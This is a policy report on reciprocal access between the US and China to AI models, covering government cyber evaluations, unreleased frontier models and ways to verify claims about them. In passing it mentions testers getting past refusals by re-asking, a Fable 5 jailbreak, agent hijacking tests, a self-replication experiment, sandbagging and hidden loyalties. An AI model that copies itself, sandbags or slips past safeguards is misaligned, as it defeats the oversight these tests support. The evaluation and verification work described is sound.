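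Critics can also question which models CAISI compares. Tom's Hardware (2025) pointed out that the first DeepSeek report left out V3.2, which DeepSeek released that same week. Evaluations that take weeks can't avoid this, so their reports tend to describe models that are no longer the newest. The cost comparison also depends heavily on the choice of American model. For V4 Pro, only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini, passed CAISI's filters for similar price and performance, and V4 Pro was cheaper than it on five of seven benchmarks.

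The eight-month figure also favours China because it compares only publicly released models. It leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. American labs' lead over Chinese labs was probably longer than the eight months between their public models.

CAISI may also have a political reason to favor American models, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first report by declaring that "American AI dominates". But later reports include findings favorable to Chinese labs. One reported DeepSeek's cost advantage, and the next found that a Chinese lab had probably released the most capable open-weight model in the world.

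### GLM-5.2 and the British figures

That model was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) described excitement in Silicon Valley over its apparent ability to match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on agent tasks, and Z.ai itself placed its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model lower, with overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

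This report is the clearest of the five about access. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran them on its own cloud servers and sent nothing to Z.ai's API. It chose a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to customers. To check its set-up, CAISI reproduced two of the company's published scores.

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 thirty openly malicious hacking requests, and it refused most of them. It did not refuse any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits with no stated criminal purpose. Agents running on it withstood all 31 publicly known hijacking attacks. Nine months earlier, CAISI had found DeepSeek's models much more vulnerable to hijacking.

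Having the weights on its servers gave CAISI a private, stable copy of GLM-5.2 with no outside filters, but it tested that copy much as it would have tested a hosted model. It did not train out the model's refusals and measure the result, though the weights made this possible, and it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. It also didn't report any fine-tuning to bring out hidden ability or any inspection of the model's activations.

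UK AISI ran similar tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave 70 short hacking tasks to GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with five attempts at each, and did not use the developers' own hosting. It also tested the models on simulated computer networks. The institute concluded that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers got past this by asking again.

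The lag depends on the model, the subject and the type of test:

| Model and subject | Closest American model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | GPT-5 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's chosen tests | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months | CAISI, from DeepSeek's data |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months | CAISI |
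| GLM-5.2, hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | UK AISI |

The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's hacking skills, even though UK AISI used its own tasks. In UK AISI's tests, Chinese models seemed to do better on short exercises than on long attacks, which require a model to follow a plan over many steps. UK AISI treats its network simulations as weaker evidence because it has few of them. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to draw out their best performance.

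Estimates from outside government fall in a similar range. A Mozilla report put the lag at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November 2026, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The eight-month figure was reasonable for one model in one month, but treating it as a constant would be a mistake.

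### Testing Kimi K3 before its weights were out

CAISI and UK AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Moonshot didn't post the 1.56 terabytes of weights until 27 July (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), so the testers cannot have used the public download.

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not state how the agencies got access to the model, only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" limited them to a selection of tests. When the assessment was published, Moonshot offered K3 to the public only as a hosted model. In its own article that month, UK AISI promised to test K3 on the same basis as the other open-weight models once the weights were public, which suggests that the joint test had a different basis. The agencies most likely tested K3 as customers, with black-box access. Moonshot could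 have lent them a private copy, but nothing suggests that it did.

ExploitBench, the main test, gives a model a faulty version of the software that runs web scripts in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that repairs it. The model then has to build the most powerful attack it can. K3 scored 32%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) puts the average for the leading American models at 76.2%, but the models are unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine. The American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

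The agencies also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The exercise has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result is evidence of a threat to small and badly protected companies rather than to well-guarded ones.

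None of these results needed white-box access, but testing without the weights still had drawbacks. The estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than the other models' estimates. If the testers did use the API, Moonshot could also have seen every task they set. A small benefit is that the test would have covered any filters on Moonshot's servers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

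Later Chinese models seem to have come much closer to the American ones in hacking. An American AI developer reported in September 2026 that the newest model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which was then five months old. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described this finding in a November joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees added that NIST called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released. One developer's finding about a competitor deserves some caution, but UK AISI had warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would soon make the same jump as Mythos Preview.

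### Tests the public does not see

Governments have published less about their rivals' models than their access would allow, partly for political reasons. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and party talking points. CAISI's first two reports did so, but the three from 2026 contain no such results. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the select committee, wrote to Lutnick in August 2026 to ask why CAISI had stopped publishing these results and whether it would test future models. The letter also cites press reports that CAISI was blocked from publishing assessments and that the White House had removed two of its leaders within a few months.

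Agencies may know much more than they have published. The House committees received classified briefings and attached a classified annex to their report. If American intelligence services have fine-tuned Chinese models or searched them for hidden behaviour, they would have little reason to announce it.

### Chinese work on American models

The best-documented Chinese use of American weights was to build a military tool. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, Reuters, November 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of whom worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. They fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters on about 100,000 military dialogue records to make ChatBIT, a system meant for gathering intelligence and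 supporting operational decisions. Reuters also found that two researchers at a state-owned aviation company had used Llama 2 in work on airborne electronic warfare.

The researchers did need the weights for this work, because the weights let them train the model on military material without showing that material to an American company. Meta, whose licence forbade military use, called the work unauthorised. A few days later, Meta opened Llama to American national security agencies.

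It is doubtful that the Chinese military gained much. The paper did not say whether anyone had deployed ChatBIT, and Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, called 100,000 records a drop in the ocean compared with the trillions of tokens used to train a model. American weights have also become less attractive since then. According to Just Security, the Chinese military is adopting Chinese models, which now outrank the published American ones.

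Chinese researchers have also tested American models for dangers. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, tested whether a model running as an agent could make a working copy of itself on the same computer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in half of the trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. A model can copy its weights only if it can access the file, so the researchers could not have run this experiment on a hosted model. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which compared Chinese and American models, including closed ones, on risks such as cyberattacks and deception. It found that none had crossed what it defined as a red line.

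Chinese testers can use closed American models only through whatever service they can reach. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, and Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control. But according to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities. Just Security repeats a charge by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. A state laboratory could use the same routes for testing, but it would have only black-box access, and the American company could cut it off. It also could not reach models that are not on sale this way, and a Chinese request for access to Mythos was unsuccessful.

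### What each government has learned

American officials now have dated measurements of the minimum that Chinese labs can do. They know what the models cost to run, which attacks work on them and which subjects they distort. According to Just Security, Chinese developers do not publish the extensive safety documentation that American ones do, so much of this would be hard to learn without access to the models.

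Chinese officials have been in a worse position to learn about American models, and not only because they lack the weights. When CAISI measured the full ability of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it used versions with the outer safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot get. A Chinese laboratory that reached GPT-5.5 through a reseller would run into those safeguards, and every blocked answer would count as a failure. Any chart the laboratory drew of the two countries' progress would probably understate how well American models can hack.

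China gets some benefit from the American tests because CAISI publishes the results. Z.ai can read which attacks worked on GLM-5.2 and which failed. The same report lists scores for Mythos Preview on nine benchmarks, including 57.2% on ExploitBench. Chinese officials who want to know what that model can do have to start from figures like these, which they cannot check.

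## Why do demands for reciprocity turn to unreleased models?

Both governments can complain that they have no access to the most important models. Chinese officials cannot try out Mythos Preview, and American officials cannot download whatever Moonshot is training now. The seriousness of the complaint depends on how far the labs' unreleased models are ahead of their released ones, and the evidence on this is much better for American labs than for Chinese ones.

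### What American labs hold back

Anthropic has given unusually exact dates for Mythos Preview. It writes in the model's *system card*, a report on its abilities and risks, that staff began to use an early version on 24 February 2026. Because of worrying signs during training, Anthropic first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's own systems, which it had never done before an internal launch. In tests, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, without human help. On 7 April, exactly six weeks after staff began using it, Anthropic released the model to a small number of partners for defensive security work only.

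The public waited until 9 June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to *Behold Mythos!*, these are the same model, except that Fable 5 does not answer prompts about security, biology, chemistry or distillation. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) says that the older Opus 4.8 answers such prompts instead. Ordinary customers thus got a restricted version 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff started using the Preview. The two lines remain separate, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the page for the current version, still warns that making models as capable as Mythos Preview generally available carries risks.

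OpenAI has repeatedly published results from models it had not released. An internal version of Astra, then its next major model, solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science that had each been open for at least a decade. The computation cost roughly $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. While Astra was still unreleased, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework.

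By September 2026 OpenAI had an internal model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced with this model, that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Mathematicians had been unable to settle the question for about 90 years. OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August and put it to work on 1 September, before training finished. A group of about 10,000 agents working at the same time found the proof in about 88 hours. During the project, OpenAI moved its agents to a version of the model that had been trained further.

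In the most recent example, on 4 December, OpenAI released a formal proof that the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepted it. The proof shows that at least one space has a continuous correspondence with the four-dimensional sphere but no smooth one. Six accompanying papers, which OpenAI attributes to an internal model, claim further results, including that infinitely many such spaces exist. The lead paper takes a different route from the formal proof, and specialists have only begun to examine the six papers. OpenAI has not named the model, so it could be the one from September or a newer one. If it is the September model, OpenAI had been using it for three months.

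Outsiders can check this mathematics without access to the model, because Lean checks a proof the same way no matter who or what wrote it. But a foreign government would care more about what else the model could do, such as whether it could hack into a bank, and outsiders can't learn that from the proof.

American officials probably know more about unreleased models than the public, but may not know everything. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups for testing, including government organisations. In 2025, The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argued that internal models are the real frontier of American AI and the most likely target for Chinese spies. It warned that Chinese hackers could end up knowing more about them than American security officials.

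### What Chinese labs hold back

Chinese labs do not publish the weights of all their models. ByteDance withholds the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba withholds those of Qwen4-Max. But anyone who can buy access to these hosted models can test them. There is far less evidence of strong Chinese models that nobody outside the lab can use.

Moonshot has to test its models before selling them, so its staff must have had Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro for some time before the company began hosting them. Moonshot has not given the dates. It is also working on a successor, as every leading lab presumably is. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 allows for a model that the company hosts but does not publish, and for one that it neither hosts nor publishes, though the policy is not evidence that a model of the second kind exists.

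| Model | From internal use to first outside users | From internal use to the general public | From hosting to published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 6 weeks | 15 weeks, as Fable 5 | Weights not published |
| Internal model of September 2026 (OpenAI) | Unknown | Unknown | Weights not published |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Unknown | Unknown | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | Unknown | Unknown | Nearly 2 weeks |

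What remains unknown about Moonshot may reflect its disclosure habits more than its models. Chinese officials can read Anthropic's long safety report on a model that the company was withholding from nearly everyone, but American officials have nothing comparable to read about Moonshot's internal testing.

There are some reasons to expect a smaller reserve of unreleased models in China. Labs that are short of chips have less computing power to spare for a large model that earns nothing, and they depend on new releases to attract users. Gordon (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the world's best models. That would be an odd claim if DeepSeek had an unreleased model that beat them, unless it wanted to mislead. None of this rules out a stronger model in a military or state laboratory. American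 labs seem likely to have the larger reserve, but there is direct evidence only about what American labs hold.

### The two arguments

Suppose an open-weight state and a closed-weight state are negotiating mutual access. The open-weight state can say it has already shown its models, because the other government has downloaded them and studied them in private. The open-weight state's testers can use the other side's models only as customers, if the companies accept them at all, and then only with black-box access and safeguards in place. The open-weight state concludes that the other side owes it comparable access.

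The closed-weight side can answer that published models prove nothing about unreleased ones. A published model shows what a lab could build, and was willing to give away, on a certain date, but a government that fears a sudden attack on its power grid needs to know what the lab has now. On this view, the open-weight side has shown the models that matter least and should show its unreleased ones.

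The first argument is right that access is unequal, although it is a separate question whether a state can claim credit for what its companies gave away for their own reasons. The second is right that published weights have a limit. But if unreleased models are the ones that count, the United States, which makes this argument, would have more to disclose, because it probably has the larger reserve at present. An American negotiator who asked to see Moonshot's next flagship would have to expect a request to see OpenAI's internal model.

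The open-weight side is unlikely to get the weights of the other side's hosted models, even if it asks for them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI depend on those weights for their income, and a rival state that had them could run the models itself and use them to train its own. The Cipher Brief lists much the same consequences for a theft of internal models, including their use by the Chinese military. Customer access is easier to get, but Chinese users already have some of it through resellers, whether or not the companies approve. The open-weight side has no other way to examine an unreleased model, and a supervised test would be a smaller concession for the other side than handing over weights.

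The closed-weight side has even less choice about what to request, because it already has all the weights the other side has published, permanently and for free. It can only ask for the unreleased models and a few hosted ones, such as Qwen4-Max.

Governments also have a reason unrelated to fairness to care about unreleased models, which can have effects before anyone outside the lab uses them. OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for a day before letting its own staff use it widely, and OpenAI's September model was proving theorems within days of starting training. An agreement that covered models only from release would not have applied to any of this.

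Chinese and American experts have argued less about access than about whether the other country regulates its labs properly. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* is a participant's account of unofficial talks between the two countries, written just before their leaders met in Beijing in May 2026. Chinese participants pointed out that China already makes companies file their models with regulators, while the United States has no general federal law on AI, and asked why Americans should lead the conversation. American participants were more concerned with future models that might deceive people or escape control.

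The same account suggests two reasons why the United States would want China to adopt similar controls. If American labs have to wait for a government review before each release, Chinese labs gain time on them. And if American labs restrict access to a model that can break into computer systems while a Chinese lab publishes its equivalent, criminals and terrorists can use the Chinese one. An American negotiator who accepts the second reason would see published models as part of the problem, and is unlikely to treat publication as a favour that deserves something in return.

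### The dispute over Mythos

The nearest thing to a Chinese demand for access came in the spring of 2026, at a private meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. The meeting was a *Track 2* dialogue, a type of unofficial meeting that often prepares the way for formal talks. A representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials there for access to Mythos, and Anthropic refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times, adds that the news alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council.

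This was not an official request from the Chinese government. American officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved it, and they may be right, since governments can use unofficial meetings to try out requests they might later want to disown. But that is the officials' judgement, and they have an interest in the matter. The request was also to a company, for access to its product, which is quite different from a proposal that two states inspect each other's models.

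Anthropic had reasons to refuse besides the danger of Mythos Preview. In 2025 it had barred companies under Chinese control from all its services, citing American national security. But Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries, including Japan and South Korea, eventually received access to the model through Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic let selected organisations use it to find flaws in their own software. To Beijing, this must have looked more like favouring America's friends than guarding against a dangerous technology.

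In June the American government intervened, and its own allies also lost access for a few weeks. On 2 June President Trump signed an order for federal agencies to screen selected frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. On 12 June, according to the Stimson Center, Amazon warned senior White House officials that it had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

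The order's restrictions lasted 18 days. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick told Anthropic in a second letter, dated 30 June, that it no longer needed a licence to export either model. Anthropic then restored global access to Fable 5. Lutnick explained that the government had been working with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

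The order changed little for China directly, because Anthropic's own rules already excluded Chinese companies. Those rules stayed in force when the order ended, so company policy rather than a government ban on these models now keeps those companies out. Later reports can wrongly suggest that the ban still stands. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, for example, mentions that the United States cut off foreign access in June but not that it reversed the decision.

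The order did help the case for open weights. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Gordon that this was the first time a government had ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. Z.ai used the occasion to advertise its newly released GLM-5.2, writing that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal by a handful of rules at any moment". Its shares rose by over 30% in a day. A government service built on Fable 5 would have stopped working overnight, but one running on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would have been unaffected.

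It also became harder for American officials to present access to Mythos as a private matter between Anthropic and its customers. The company had made the decision in Singapore, but after June it was clear that the American government could decide who abroad could use a model. A Chinese negotiator could therefore reasonably take up the question with Washington instead. However, the order only forbade sharing, and did not show that the government could force a company to open its model to a rival state.

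The dispute continued in August as officials prepared for AI talks ahead of President Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September. Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials feared someone might use Mythos as an offensive weapon against their country and resented Anthropic's refusal to let China use it even for ordinary purposes. The Next Web cites a test in which Mythos wrote working exploit code at the first attempt more than 83% of the time. According to the same report, Chinese officials were drafting possible responses in case the United States acted first, such as putting American AI companies on a list of restricted entities. Since Anthropic does no business in China, listing it would have been mostly symbolic.

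Ordinary access to Mythos would resolve only part of the Chinese complaint. Chinese companies could find flaws in their own software, as Japanese and Korean institutions had done, which would make an attack with Mythos somewhat less dangerous. But Beijing would not learn from it what the American military or intelligence services do with the model, or what Anthropic is training next, so officials worried about a weapon would have to ask for something other than ordinary access.

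China's public conditions for the talks were different again. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes a post of 30 August by Yuyuantantian, a social media account that is affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often signals official thinking. The account wrote that the United States must prove, before any substantive discussion, that its own AI companies are subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. It also wanted all the participants to decide jointly what counts as a real security threat and what is merely competition, and accused the United States of trying to make its own safety boundaries the default for the world.

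The post asked for equal rules. It did not ask to inspect any American model or present China's published weights as something the United States should reciprocate. But rules on disclosure and audits would probably reach unreleased models eventually, since an audit that began after release would come too late for a model like Mythos Preview. The two governments would then have to decide which models each must disclose.

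### Four rules of equivalence

Reciprocity means that each side gives access equivalent to what it receives, but there are several ways to measure equivalence, and they lead to very different obligations. An invented example shows how different. Suppose that both sides accept a single scale of ability. State O, an open-weight state, has published a model at level 100 and keeps an unreleased one at 105. State C, a closed-weight state, sells access to a hosted model at 115 and keeps an unreleased one at 125. Four possible rules would oblige them to show the following:

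| Rule | State O shows | State C shows | Who would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal depth for released models | Nothing more | 115, with its weights | O |
| Equal stage of development | 105 | 125 | C, compared with the two rules below |
| Every model above 110 | Nothing | 115 and 125 | O, until it reaches 110 itself |
| Every model above the best published one | 105 | 115 and 125 | Neither side's first choice |

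Under a rule of equal depth for released models, each side gives the same kind of access to whatever it has released. O has already given white-box access to its 100 model, so C would have to do the same for its 115 model. This rule applies the open-weight side's argument directly. C's best model starts 20 levels above O's, but once O has the weights of the 115 model, it can run that model instead of its own 105 model, and C's lead falls to 10. C would almost certainly refuse, because it would give away half its lead and its main commercial product and learn nothing about O's 105 model in return.

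Even O might be less pleased with this rule than it first appears. Its industry would like the weights of the 115 model, but its security officials are presumably more worried about the 125 model, which the rule leaves hidden.

For the other three rules, suppose that showing a model means letting the other side's experts test it under supervision, without giving them the weights. C's lead then stays at 20 under all three rules, and the two sides exchange only information.

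Under a rule of **equal stage of development**, each side shows its best unreleased model, so O shows 105 and C shows 125. This is close to what the closed-weight side argues for, because it gives O no credit for having published anything. C has to show its most advanced model, but in return it sees one it could not have downloaded. C learns little if it was already fairly sure that O's best model was near 105, but the test is valuable if C thought O might have anything up to 120, provided that O really shows its best.

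The word "stage" would need a careful definition. OpenAI's September model was still in training when it solved the Navier–Stokes problem. A rule for models in internal use would have included it, unlike a rule for finished models.

**Every model above 110.** This rule looks at what a model can do and ignores who made it or whether anyone has released it. It has an obvious justification if dangerous abilities begin at about that level. It also happens to cover both of C's models and neither of O's, so O would support it on grounds of safety and C would suspect other motives. Most of the bargaining would probably be about the number:

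- At 104, O would have to show its 105 model, and the outcome would be the same as under the rule based on the best published model.
- At 120, only C's 125 model would qualify, and C's hosted model would be exempt.
- At 130, nobody would have to show anything yet.

O's advantage under this rule lasts only until its next model reaches 112, when O will have to show that model. If O's labs are improving quickly, its government may want a higher threshold after all, and C may be more willing to accept 110 because it expects the rule to bind both sides soon.

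The rule covers every model stronger than the best published one. Anyone can already examine published models, which reach level 100, so the rule applies only to O's model at 105 and C's models at 115 and 125. DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights uses a similar yardstick. The threshold rises as labs publish stronger models, so the two governments would not have to negotiate a new number every few months.

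O could also escape its obligation by publishing the weights of its 105 model. The threshold would then rise to 105, so O would have nothing to show, while C would still have to show both of its models. C could likewise publish its 115 model, leaving only the 125 model to show. The rule therefore rewards publication, which O may like, but a government worried about what criminals could do with published weights would consider that a serious fault.

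If each side wants to see as much and show as little as possible, the two sides rank the last three rules in opposite order. O prefers the fixed threshold, under which it sees both of C's models and shows none. Its second choice is the rule based on the best published model, under which it sees the same two models but has to show its own. Its last choice is equal stage, under which it shows its own model and sees only one of C's. The rule based on the best published model is the second choice for both sides, which makes it the natural compromise.

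That ranking could change if a side wants its rival to see its strength. C might want O to know about the 125 model to deter it, or O might show its 105 model to prove that it isn't hiding anything better. Showing a model would then have a benefit as well as a drawback, which might make agreement easier.

China and the United States fit the example only roughly. China also has models that are available only as hosted services, so a rule requiring equally deep access to released models would oblige Alibaba to open Qwen4-Max. Beijing could not just support that rule and wait for American weights. China may also object to rules that cover unreleased models, even though anyone can examine the open-weight models Chinese companies have published. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese experts fear joint testing would be used to spy on China's leading AI companies and on sensitive industrial or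 government data. The author expects China to treat deep white-box inspection as a red line, although purely black-box promises may be hard to verify.

A single scale of ability is the least realistic part of the example. DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's gave very different lags for V4 Pro, so two governments could easily disagree about whether a model is above 110. The result would also depend on which ability was tested. Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking skills, so the model might fall below a threshold for cyberattacks and above one for general ability. The American government would probably care most about hacking and biological weapons, and the choice of tests would determine which Chinese models it got to see.

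## How could a claim about an unreleased model be checked?

Any agreement that covers unreleased models will require each government to make statements about files the other can't download. A government might declare that:

- none of its labs has a model stronger than a stated one;
- a particular unreleased model can, or cannot, do certain things;
- a lab built that model under agreed rules, such as a ceiling on training compute or a ban on certain data.

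Three studies examine how a rival could check such statements. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how soon dozens of methods could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) sorts types of agreement by whether states could verify them. All three assume that a state might put great effort into cheating.

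The claim that nothing stronger exists is the hardest to check, because it covers every lab, military unit and data centre in the country, and a single hidden file makes it false. A claim about one model is easier to check because the lab can hand over the file for testing. Baker and colleagues divide inspection into four tasks, two for declared computing and two for undeclared computing. Inspectors have to establish that declared computing took place as described, that the resulting models have the required properties, that known data centres did no other large job, and that there are no unknown data centres. The whole check is only as good as its weakest part, because a cheating state will choose the route that inspectors watch least well. If a lab claims only that it ran a certain job, inspectors need to do only the first of these tasks.

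### Fixing the declaration

Inspectors need to know that the model they test is the one the lab declared. They can check this with a *cryptographic hash*, a short string, often 64 characters long, that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. A lab can therefore give a foreign government the hash in January and keep the file. If inspectors receive a file in June, they calculate its hash and compare the two strings. Harack and colleagues propose that labs also commit to their code and data in this way.

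Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing a model's hash at the end of training, during the test and in daily use. An unreleased model has no public API through which testers could compare answers, so the daily-use hash has to come from the machines on which the lab's staff run the model.

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but the lab may have a better file that it never declared. Hashes also go out of date quickly, because every update to a model produces a new one. OpenAI, for example, updated its model in the middle of the Navier–Stokes project. Scher and Thiergart discuss tamper-resistant logs that could show how one version developed from another, but the technology still has gaps.

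### Testing a declared model

Neither government is likely to accept a test on the other's computers. The lab could lose its weights if the test ran on the testers' computers, and the testers could reveal their questions, some of which may concern weapons, if it ran on the lab's. Baker and colleagues propose a small *trusted cluster* that both sides partly control. The testing government supplies and operates the chips. The lab's government controls what leaves the building, including by searching the operators for storage devices and, if necessary, shielding the room against radio signals. Harack and colleagues similarly propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together.

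The main protection against leaks is to let a lot of information in and very little out. A "pass" or "fail" result is one bit. Kimi K3's published weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about 12 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle out a model of that size through such results. But even a few kilobytes could contain a valuable algorithm or some of the training data.

Pass marks are a poor basis for an investigation. The evaluators in the sandbagging contest misjudged three of the five models even after being allowed to train them. Inspectors would also want to see intermediate results, and each one would increase the amount of information that could leak. Baker and colleagues consider physically isolating volunteer human inspectors, or using AI agents that investigate inside the cluster and have their memory wiped afterwards. Using agents looks more practical now than it did in 2025, but both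 governments would have to trust the agent. A published model would be a natural candidate because each side could examine it beforehand, although current tools might miss a hidden loyalty.

A claim that the model can't do something is especially hard to test, because testers have to show that they have drawn out its full ability. Scher and Thiergart think this may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

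Both governments could use a published model to check the testing facility before running a secret one there. They would compare the model's scores at the facility with those they get at home, and a discrepancy would reveal faulty or doctored equipment without putting secret weights at risk. Any published model would work, including one from a third country, so a state that keeps its weights closed would benefit as much as one that publishes them.

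A published model closely related to the unreleased one is even more useful. Inspectors given early access to Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, could have compared it on every task with K3, whose weights were already public. If the newer model had done worse at a task such as hacking, they would have had reason to look for sandbagging or the deliberate removal of a skill. Such a comparison is much less informative when the successor has a new design and was trained from scratch.

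### Checking how the lab built it

Suppose a lab declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used no data on dangerous viruses. For inspectors to check this, the lab has to keep a full record of the training, including the data, settings and regular checkpoints. Inspectors then pick short stretches of the training at random and repeat them in the secured facility. They might load checkpoint 412, train it on the data the lab says came next, and see whether the result matches checkpoint 413. This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run.

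A dishonest lab could try to invent the record. It might start from the finished weights of a forbidden model and construct a plausible series of checkpoints leading up to them. Baker and colleagues describe several defences:

- Inspectors can require starting weights and a data order that are verifiably random, so that the lab can't choose them to suit a forgery.
- They can check whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it saw most recently, as real models do.
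- They can limit the computing power available for making forgeries, if they know what the lab's chips are doing.

Researchers have run only limited experiments on these defences. A random data order is also impossible when a model generates its own training material while it learns, which happens in much reinforcement learning. Labs often use this in post-training, so the method may work worst there, and post-training is a growing part of training.

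Random sampling is better for confirming a total than for finding something small. It might show that at least 90% of the data followed the rules, but it could easily miss a small collection of virus data. A compute ceiling is therefore easier to verify than a ban on a particular kind of data.

The lab's chips could also keep the record themselves. Some AI chips already offer *Confidential Computing*, a feature that runs only a program both parties have approved and releases only its result. UK AISI has tried such features in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. But in 2024 the feature on Nvidia's H100 worked on only one chip at a time, and a model like Kimi K3 needs far more. Intel also counted 55 security flaws found in a single year in its own and AMD's versions of this and related technologies. And in a US–China agreement, each side would have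 to trust chips that the other's companies might have designed.

Separate devices on the network cables would avoid some of this. They could log or hash a sample of the data passing between chips. They can also be much simpler than an AI chip, so both sides could take some apart to look for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues estimate that engineers might design and build such devices within months, while new features inside AI chips would take years to reach enough of the world's hardware.

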